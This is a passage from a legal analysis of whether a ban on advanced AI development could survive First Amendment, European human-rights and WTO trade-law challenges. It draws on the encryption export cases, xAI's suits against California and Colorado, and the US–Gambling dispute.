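The export rules failed the first two requirements, so the majority did not need to decide whether the third applied. Officials had 90 days to rule on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court. Officials could also refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion.

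Richey had asked why the government restricted code, while Fletcher asked how much power officials had over what people published. The government argued that code was different from other writing because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that speech is still protected when it has a practical use. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought most people exported encryption code to use it rather than to discuss it. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how officials had applied the rules to him, but not the whole licensing system.

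The majority's decision was narrow. It did not cover object code, and Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She also noted that prior restraint may be lawful when publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

The decision stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, even in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, although lawyers can still use its arguments. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

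### Junger and what remains of the law

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997, the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under the controls. It let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software.

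A trial judge found that encryption code was mainly functional and so ruled against Junger in 1998. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. Martin (2000), writing for the court in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider what the code can do when deciding whether the government may restrict it.

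Martin said intermediate scrutiny was the relevant test but did not decide whether the export controls passed it. Because the rules had changed, he sent the case back to the trial court. His holding that source code is protected is still binding in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. He also wrote that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The government could struggle to show this when defending a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligent system.

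### PGP, foreign products and lost sales

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated whether Zimmermann had broken export law, though a conviction would not have recalled the copies already in circulation. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

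MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program, so the exemption for books became a practical way to export software.

In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University and the software company Network Associates counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. Network Associates owned PGP, so it had an interest in showing that the controls were useless, and the count is weak evidence of how good the products were or how many people used them. The Bureau of Export Administration answered that a small group of leading companies still supplied much of the world's encryption. Both sides had a point, since a determined criminal could easily find strong encryption but ordinary offices used whatever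 came with their American software.

Estimates of the cost to American companies varied widely. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that supported Bernstein in court, forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. A National Research Council panel had suggested that the controls affected at least a few hundred million dollars in sales a year. The companies' basic complaint was still sound, because foreign customers who cared about security had good reason to buy elsewhere.

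Free software made the controls even harder to enforce. If an American group published an operating system without encryption, programmers elsewhere could add it. In 1999 Werner Koch, a German programmer, released a free replacement for PGP, and the German government helped pay for its development.

### From the order of 1996 to the rules of 2000

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. The order let Commerce consider whether similar products were available abroad but did not require it to (White House, 1996), so the move was less of a concession to business than it appeared. In a memorandum the same day, Clinton (1996) told officials to return encryption to the Munitions List if a future export law did not allow adequate controls. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce with the work.

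During 1997 and 1998, the administration let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The 1993 Clipper system had also included a way for the government to decrypt communications, and few people had adopted it. Foreign customers had little reason to want a product that gave the American government such access.

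Congress was also losing patience with the controls. In 1999, a bill to loosen them passed all five House committees that had to consider it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this let the administration keep control of the rules, and that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

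The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most non-government customers outside embargoed countries. People who made source code freely available to the public only had to notify the government. By October, companies could export most encryption products to 23 friendly countries without waiting for a review. Officials still decided 1,094 licence applications that fiscal year but refused only nine.

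The government changed the rules before any appeals court had issued a lasting decision on whether the old ones were constitutional. Karn, Bernstein and Junger got most of what they wanted in practice, but the constitutional question stayed open.

### What the delay may have gained

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they conclude that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. Even in the 1990s, it probably helped the NSA. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. When few people use encryption, an encrypted message stands out, but when millions use it, even weak encryption makes sorting messages much harder. The controls could therefore still be useful after PGP had spread, as long as most people did not use it.

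The size of that benefit is secret. Clinton stated in his order that the relevant facts could not be made public without revealing classified information. The best available check is the 1996 report of a National Research Council panel, because 13 of the panel's 16 members had security clearances and many had worked in government. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended looser controls.

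The delay also weakened security long after the law changed. Many websites continued to support the old export-strength encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers to use it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Encryption software needed no scarce materials. Snuffle was a short program, and PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so the failure to contain encryption is weak evidence that governments could not stop frontier training. The record of the chip controls is much better evidence of whether they could.

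Finished models are more like PGP. Anyone with a gigabit connection could copy the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three and a half hours, and no government could recall all the copies. But users need a server to run the model, so a ban could restrict its use more easily than the United States could restrict PGP. After the June 2026 order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, the Solicitors Journal (2026) noted that companies can keep a closed model on their own computers and decide who gets access. It warned that open models keep improving and may soon offer similar abilities on cheaper hardware.

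An AI ban would also have less room for failure than the encryption controls did. The NSA could benefit from keeping encryption uncommon even though thousands of people had PGP. If MIRI is right about the danger, one developer who builds superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Delay would still be valuable if governments used it to make AI safer or to bring more countries into the ban, but not if they only waited while better algorithms reduced the number of chips a developer needed.

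The speech rulings also do not apply neatly to model weights. *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers write it for one another to read, and nobody reads weights that way. Kimi's would fill roughly a billion pages if printed as text. Courts might treat weights more like object code, on which Fletcher expressly did not rule. xAI's lawsuits now raise the separate question of whether building a model is protected speech.

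Research papers and training code are much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish. MIRI's draft would forbid some AI research and allow other work only under monitoring. Fletcher wrote that stopping the flow of scientific ideas strikes at the heart of the First Amendment. If another court adopted her reasoning, a licensing system for AI research would need clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. Even with those safeguards, an outright ban on publishing a better training method would be hard to defend. The government would have to show that a paper threatened direct and immediate harm, but the feared disaster might be years and many further discoveries away.

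## xAI's lawsuits against California and Colorado, and whether building a model is protected speech

The encryption cases gave source code some protection as speech but did not address the training of AI models. xAI has since sued California and Colorado, which regulate AI developers, and argues that developing a model is a form of expression. Neither state tried to ban advanced AI, but if the courts agree with xAI, the government would have to justify a ban on training under the First Amendment.

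### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to build it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since 2022 but exempts those made only for security, operating aircraft or national defence.

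xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to suspend the law while the case continued. Its speech claim starts from a settled rule that the First Amendment protects a choice not to speak, even about plain facts. xAI then went further. A model draws its conclusions from its training data, it argued, so forcing a developer to reveal the data is an indirect attempt to influence the "viewpoints espoused by xAI's models". As evidence, the company cited a legislative analysis that mentioned identifying bias. It also argued that the exemptions favour some ideas, such as those in data for aviation models, over others, such as those in data for creative writing.

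xAI made two further claims, that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and that it is too vague. The trade-secret claim fits awkwardly with the speech claim. xAI describes its choice of data as something it hides from everyone outside the company, whereas expression normally has an audience. The company can reply that the audience hears the result in the answers of Grok, its chatbot.

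California says the law gives consumers facts they can use to choose between products, which is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in the appeal, compares the summary to the ingredient list on a food label.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the three tests he could have used:

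- **Strict scrutiny** requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Laws rarely survive it.
- ***Central Hudson***, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly, without being more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer*** lets a government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

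Bernal chose the *Central Hudson* test. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare models. He rejected the argument about viewpoints because the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and the law doesn't ask developers to report bias or change their models' answers. He hesitated to use the easier *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He also thought it too early to decide whether California was asking for more than it needed. xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But Bernal left the main dispute open, writing that the company had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure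 law* (2026).

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI's case. They mentioned recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by early December. Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without suing, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks weakens the claim that the law forces companies to give away valuable secrets. xAI itself posted a limited disclosure as a precaution.

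The California case will probably not settle whether a government can stop a company from training a model. The lenient rules for commercial disclosures do not apply to a ban, so xAI could lose its challenge to a disclosure requirement and still win one against a ban. A broad victory for xAI would make a ban harder to police, though, because both MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill rely on reports from developers. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that such a victory could endanger safety-reporting laws in California, Illinois and New York. Reports that go only to an agency would be less exposed to the trade-secret claim.

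### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* lists loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions among the decisions the law covered.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and here it attacked a law that would have affected how developers build their models. It argued that developing an AI model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, and that Colorado would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI said it had built Grok to follow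 evidence and reason "without regard to political correctness", and that the law would make it promote the state's opinions on racial justice, as Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports. Its best evidence was an exception in the law. Colorado did not count it as discrimination when someone used AI to increase diversity, so xAI could argue that the state had taken a side in a political dispute. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and attacked the same exception under the Equal Protection Clause, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

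Colorado can reply that turning down a loan application is an act, not an opinion, and that a bank cannot excuse discrimination on the grounds that software wrote the rejection. This argument is stronger for a bank's scoring system than for a general chatbot, because the chatbot's developer would have to change how it answers everyone.

On 27 April a magistrate judge halted enforcement without resolving the dispute. All three parties had asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might replace the law, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports. On 14 May, Colorado enacted SB 26-189, which scales back the earlier law considerably, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. xAI then had 28 days to amend its complaint or ask for an injunction, HR Dive (2026) reports. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI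 Law* says the new law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged and may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. SB 24-205 therefore never took effect in its original form, and the suit has not established that developing a model is expression.

xAI has also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. A federal court refused to block that law on 31 July and again on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

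### What the judge declined to hold in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Megan Garcia of Florida sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, claiming that the product was defective and had harmed him. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's conversations, as it protects films and video games.

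In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She left the question open, although news reports often said she had ruled that AI output is not speech. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it kept part of its First Amendment defence.

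In January 2026, Garcia and defendants Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and it does not bind other judges. A lawyer defending an AI ban could cite it only as a sign that some judges want an explanation before they give a model's output the same protection as a book.

### Whether training a model is speech

An activity is not protected just because it eventually produces speech. Newspapers, for example, must obey fire codes and labour laws. But a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by restricting a step that comes before the speech. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it said that creating and spreading information are both speech.

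*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the closest precedent on software. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted on his website a program called DeCSS that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York held that the program was speech because programmers could read it, but that Congress could restrict it because of what it did when a computer ran it. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or linking to sites that offered it.

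Under *Corley*, the code that engineers write to train a model is probably speech. Running that code on 100,000 chips for two months looks much more like conduct, because nobody reads the trillions of small adjustments to the weights. xAI's own description helps the government here, because it makes training sound like an industrial process. In its California motion, xAI says that the first stage of training takes thousands of processors, weeks of work and millions of dollars.

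xAI has a better precedent in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but it said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards. A developer does something similar when it decides which texts to train on, and more clearly when it rewards a model for certain answers. If a law told xAI to make Grok more progressive or more conservative, *Moody* would be a strong defence.

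It is a weaker defence against a ban on large training runs. The Court did not decide whether a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, wondered whether people make an expressive choice when they leave the decision to an AI. Developers choose a model's general manner but not most of its answers. MIRI wants a ban partly because, it says, engineers cannot control what emerges from training. If MIRI is right about that, a model is less like an edited magazine.

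### The dispute among scholars

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is speaking when a model answers. He reasons that the model has no constitutional rights, that its developer built it to say almost anything and does not know what it will say next, and that the user asked for the text but did not write it. Salib also fears that treating every output as protected speech would subject safety laws to strict scrutiny, which few could pass.

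Alan Rozenshtein similarly argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people share weights so that a computer can run them, not to explain ideas to one another as programmers do with source code. Someone might occasionally publish weights to make a point, as O'Brien did by burning his draft card, but that would not give everyone a right to distribute them.

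Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the other side in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They think developers may have speech rights in what their models produce, but put more weight on the rights of users, who read the answers and use models to write. Relying on users' rights avoids Salib's problem that a model's output has no speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, although its foreign publishers were not claiming a right themselves. Millions of people now use models to study, argue and write, so a government that could forbid models at will would have great power over what people read.

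The users' argument is very strong against an order to switch off a model because officials dislike its answers. Salib and Rozenshtein have the better case on a limit on future models, since people could keep using every existing model. But that access alone would not justify the limit, just as a government could not ban long novels because readers still had short ones. The government would also have to show that the limit addresses a danger other than the content of the models' output.

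### Whether the ban targets a message or a danger

Under the *O'Brien* test, which Karn's first judge applied to encryption code, a court considers whether the government would want the same rule if nobody were expressing anything. David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards so that it could run the draft, whatever they thought of the war. By contrast, in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court overturned a man's conviction for burning an American flag because Texas objected to the message.

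A ban that rests on the fear of losing control of AI falls under O'Brien, because the danger would be the same if the system never wrote a political sentence. But sponsors could lose this defence through the way they draft the law. If "undermining" the US government in the first Sanders–Casar summary covers propaganda, the law would target a message. A sponsor who complained in a speech that chatbots were too left-wing or too right-wing would give xAI similar evidence, although Bernal's treatment of the California testimony suggests that one remark would not be enough.

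The answer determines how much the government has to prove. The table leaves out the special tests for commercial speech, because a ban on training is not a rule about advertising or labels.

| What the court finds | What the government must show | Part of a ban it might apply to |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not restrict speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable way to pursue it | A cap on training compute |
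| The law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) | A cap on training compute, or a ban on releasing weights |
| The law depends on what people say | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to protect it (strict scrutiny) | A ban on publishing certain research |
| The law stops people from publishing in the first place (a prior restraint) | In national security cases, something close to certain and immediate grave harm | An order or licence requirement for research papers |

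### Whether a forecast of catastrophe would be enough

Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, but under *Junger* the government would still have to show that the danger is more than conjecture.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) makes that easier. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million Americans. The government did not have to prove that China had already used the data for blackmail or spying. The Court gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that China might do so, and unanimously upheld the law.

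In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court accepted the government's prediction of harm even under a stricter test than *O'Brien*'s. A group of Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully, but federal law prohibited such training. The Court applied the stricter test because the ban depended on what the Americans would say. It still upheld the ban by six votes to three, because Congress and the executive had concluded that even peaceful help could free a terrorist group's resources for violence.

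A government defending an AI ban would rely heavily on *TikTok* and *Humanitarian Law Project*, but each has limits. TikTok could have continued under a new owner, while a developer could not avoid a ban on training by selling itself. The Court also called its *TikTok* ruling narrow. *Humanitarian Law Project* covered work done in coordination with foreign terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently, even in support of those groups. It would help the government defend a rule against assisting a foreign ASI project, but it is much less relevant to an American company working alone.

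Judges also defer more readily when Congress and the president agree about a danger. President Trump wants to encourage AI, so a ban passed over his veto would reach the courts with weaker support than either of those laws had. The best evidence for a ban would be expert testimony, developers' own safety tests, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. This evidence would probably satisfy a court reviewing a temporary pause, but a permanent ban is harder to defend because the government would be predicting that no safeguard will ever be good enough.

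### A cap on training compute

A cap on compute has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge because it applies equally whether a model is trained to praise the government or to mock it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, xAI could still train a model below the compute threshold to express any opinions the company chose.

The government would first argue that the cap does not restrict speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, although the closure made it harder to sell books. Developers would reply, with some justification, that the cap is more like the tax on paper and ink, because New York's law applied to any building, whereas a cap on AI training falls on companies whose product is mostly text. A cautious government would therefore prepare to meet intermediate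 scrutiny.

Under that test, the level of the cap matters. Dozens of existing models exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of them has threatened humanity. MIRI wants a wide margin because algorithms keep improving, but a judge would ask why closer monitoring was not enough. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a 35-foot buffer zone around abortion clinics because Massachusetts had not seriously tried measures that restricted less speech. If Congress wanted its cap to survive, it would hold hearings on the alternatives, choose a number its experts could justify, and review it regularly.

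Exemptions carry a smaller risk. MIRI's proposal would let an agency exempt medical software and self-driving cars, and xAI argued that California's exemptions based on purpose were a disguised way of favouring certain ideas. Sokhansanj finds that argument weak, and it would be weaker still against an exemption for self-driving cars. An exemption for educational or news models would put the law at much greater risk, because officials would have to decide which models counted as educational or news models.

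### A ban on releasing weights

A ban on publishing weights restricts communication more directly than a cap does, because a developer who posts a model is giving a file to the public. But the government could rely on the reasoning in *Corley* almost unchanged. The court there upheld a ban on posting a program that people could read, and even on linking to it. A court that accepted that reasoning would have little trouble upholding a ban on posting weights, which are numbers that people can't interpret by reading them.

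Open-weight developers would argue that researchers do study weights. Researchers use software to find the parts of a network that respond to a particular idea, and they need the weights to check one another's work. This is a good reason to treat weights as partly expressive. Courts would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government could reduce the burden on speech by giving approved researchers access to the weights on secure computers.

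The government would find it harder to show that the ban achieved anything, because copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open models would remain in use. Its case would be stronger if it limited the ban to models more capable than any already public.

A ban's procedure matters as much as its scope. A law that forbids the release of any model above a fixed threshold and punishes violations afterwards gives officials little discretion. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead require a company to get a department's final approval before releasing an advanced model. If a model is speech, that approval is a licence to publish, and the approval process would need the safeguards that the *Bernstein* majority found missing from the export rules. An order under emergency sanctions powers would face a further obstacle, because the sanctions statute exempts informational materials.

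### A ban on publishing research

MIRI's proposed restrictions on publishing AI research would be the hardest part of a ban to defend in court. An official would have to read a paper to know whether it was illegal, so the rule would depend on the paper's content. A second problem is that the danger would come from readers learning its ideas, and spreading ideas is what the First Amendment most clearly protects.

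If the government stopped the paper before publication, it would also face the rule against prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1931, the Court had suggested that the government might be allowed to block publication of troopships' sailing dates, which an enemy could use to sink the ships the next day. A paper on a better training algorithm poses no such immediate threat.

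The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public documents and interviews. The government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out. The Act also lets the government seek a court order before anyone reveals such information.

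Warren granted the order. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage its rights, but wrongly ruling for it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Supporters of an AI ban could make nearly the same argument. Even a modest probability of extinction seems to outweigh a delay to a magazine article.

The precedent is much weaker than that quotation suggests. Warren's order was preliminary, and the government abandoned the case in September 1979 after a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional, and none has ruled on whether the government can punish a private citizen for revealing nuclear secrets worked out from public sources.

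AI also differs from the hydrogen bomb in ways that weaken the comparison. Hydrogen bombs existed in 1979, everyone agreed on what they could do, and Warren was considering a specific article about their design. The government and its contractors had done most of the research, so they had kept much of it secret from the start. AI researchers have worked in public for decades, mainly in companies and universities. A method that helps to train an ASI may also make a translation program or a hospital's scanner cheaper. Congress could declare AI algorithms born secret, but it would be classifying ideas that thousands of people already know, and the definition would cover parts of ordinary computer science.

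A government could limit some sharing of AI research with narrower rules. It can attach secrecy conditions to research it funds, and it can enforce an employee's promise to submit writings for review, as the Supreme Court allowed for a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to build a bomb if the teacher knows that the student intends to use it for a violent federal crime. Congress could similarly punish people who knowingly help a particular group train an illegal model. None of these rules would stop a privately funded professor from publicly posting a new algorithm. MIRI's compute limits would not last unless the government could stop such publication, which is the part of the plan that American law accommodates least.

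### Free expression in allied countries

A court in Paris, The Hague or London would approach the same ban differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", but governments may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a listed aim such as national security or public safety, and is necessary in a democratic society. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, judges ask whether it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. They do not sort laws into levels of scrutiny as American courts do, and they give each country some room for its own judgement.

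The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 10 to file-sharing but has given it little protection. In 2013, it rejected a complaint by two founders of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website for sharing copyrighted films and music. The Court agreed that running the site helped people exchange information, but it found the founders' convictions justified because Sweden was protecting copyright. A state that banned the release of dangerous model weights could make a similar argument, and its aim would be more serious. A compute cap would be even easier to defend, if Article 10 covered it at all.

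Research would remain the difficult case. Article 10 does not prohibit all prior restraints, but the Court examines them with particular care. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted orders that stopped British newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, but only for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987. After that it found a violation, because the information was no longer secret. A European ban on a training method would probably become indefensible for the same reason once someone published the method in China.

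National constitutions can add protection. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research without listing any grounds for limiting it, so a German government would have to show that a ban protected another constitutional value, such as human life. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Japan's constitution prohibits censorship and guarantees academic freedom. South Korea's constitution prohibits licensing and censorship of speech and the press, though it lets the legislature limit rights when national security requires it. These allies could probably all enforce a limit on chips under their existing constitutions, but a duty to stop their scientists from publishing would be much harder to honour, particularly in Germany and Japan.

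## The WTO ruling on the US ban on online gambling, and what trade law allows

Even if national courts upheld a ban on AI development, it could still violate international trade agreements. The United States, its main allies and China all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and have accepted its agreements on goods (GATT) and services (GATS). No WTO ruling has dealt with a ban on AI. The closest ruling concerns a complaint by Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country, against the US ban on online gambling.

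### How a total ban became a quota of zero

Antigua licensed companies that took bets from Americans by telephone and over the internet. Three US federal laws made that business a crime, and American prosecutors won a conviction against one Antiguan operator. Antigua challenged the laws at the WTO, where a panel hears a dispute first and the Appellate Body hears any appeal. The April 2005 appeal ruling, the WTO's *United States* (2005), is usually called *US–Gambling*.

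Under GATS, each member chooses which service industries to open to foreigners and lists them, along with any limits it wants to keep. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and written "None" under limits on services supplied from abroad. It argued that "sporting" included gambling, but the Appellate Body disagreed. The United States had therefore promised to admit foreign bookmakers, probably without meaning to. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) treats the case as an example of how such promises can have unexpected and unwelcome results.

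Article XVI of GATS forbids a member that has opened an industry from limiting the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" or the quantity of the service by quota. The United States argued that this did not cover its gambling laws because they contained no numbers. On that reading, a country could exclude all foreign bookmakers but could not limit them to ten. The Appellate Body replied that zero is a quantity, so a complete ban is a quota of zero.

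The three laws, as written, treated American and foreign bookmakers alike, but they still breached Article XVI, which forbids quotas in an open industry even when they apply equally to everyone. A government that banned an AI service for domestic and foreign suppliers alike could therefore still need an exception to justify the ban.

### The public-morals defence

Article XIV of GATS excuses measures necessary "to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The United States said remote gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud, addiction and betting by children. The Appellate Body accepted that these were serious concerns. To decide whether the ban was necessary, it weighed the importance of the American aims, how much the ban contributed to them and how much it restricted trade.

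The panel had ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this, because nobody can compare a ban with talks whose outcome is unknown. It said the complaining country must name a specific alternative. The defending country can reject an alternative that is impractical or gives less protection than the country wants. Antigua had named nothing that qualified, so the Appellate Body found the American ban necessary.

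The United States still lost, because the opening words of Article XIV bar a country from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or that disguises a restriction on trade. Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take bets on horse races by telephone or internet across state lines. American lawyers argued that this civil law could not override the criminal ones, but they did not persuade the panel, and the Appellate Body let the panel's finding stand.

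That exemption was the only reason the defence failed. The panel had also found that the United States might be prosecuting foreign bookmakers more readily than American ones, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because the evidence covered only five companies.

### Ten years for $21 million

The United States kept the exemption. It told the WTO in 2006 that its law already complied, but a panel rejected that claim in March 2007. The United States then began withdrawing its promise on gambling, which GATS allows if a country compensates the members harmed by the withdrawal. USTR, the American trade office, said the dispute would be moot once the change was complete.

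In December 2007, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for about $3.4 billion a year, but a majority of the arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its horse-race betting market. Tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antiguan shoppers more than American exporters, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead. For example, Antigua could let a local company sell copies of American films without paying the copyright owners.

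On 28 January 2013, WTO members gave Antigua final permission to retaliate against the United States, according to Raja's *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*. Antigua had complained almost ten years earlier, in March 2003, according to the timeline in the WTO Center's *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013) reports that Antigua said at the 2013 meeting that it had lost billions of dollars and thousands of jobs and had never received a settlement offer.

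Antigua appears never to have used the permission the award gave it, and the American ban stayed in place. *The Online Gambling Conflict* (Crawford, 2014) is therefore generous in seeing the award as a sign that the WTO can address the concerns of developing countries. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending.

### Five parts of an AI ban

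An AI ban would combine several measures, and trade law treats them very differently. For each measure, the table gives the main duty it might break, the best defence, and the likely result if a panel heard a complaint.

| Part of the ban | Duty it might break | Possible exception | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed ban on training at home | No quotas on open services (GATS XVI) | Human life (GATS XIV) | Almost certainly lawful |
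| Ban on foreign models | No quotas on open services (GATS XVI); equal treatment of foreign suppliers (GATS XVII) | Human life or public order (GATS XIV) | Probably lawful if equally capable American models are banned too |
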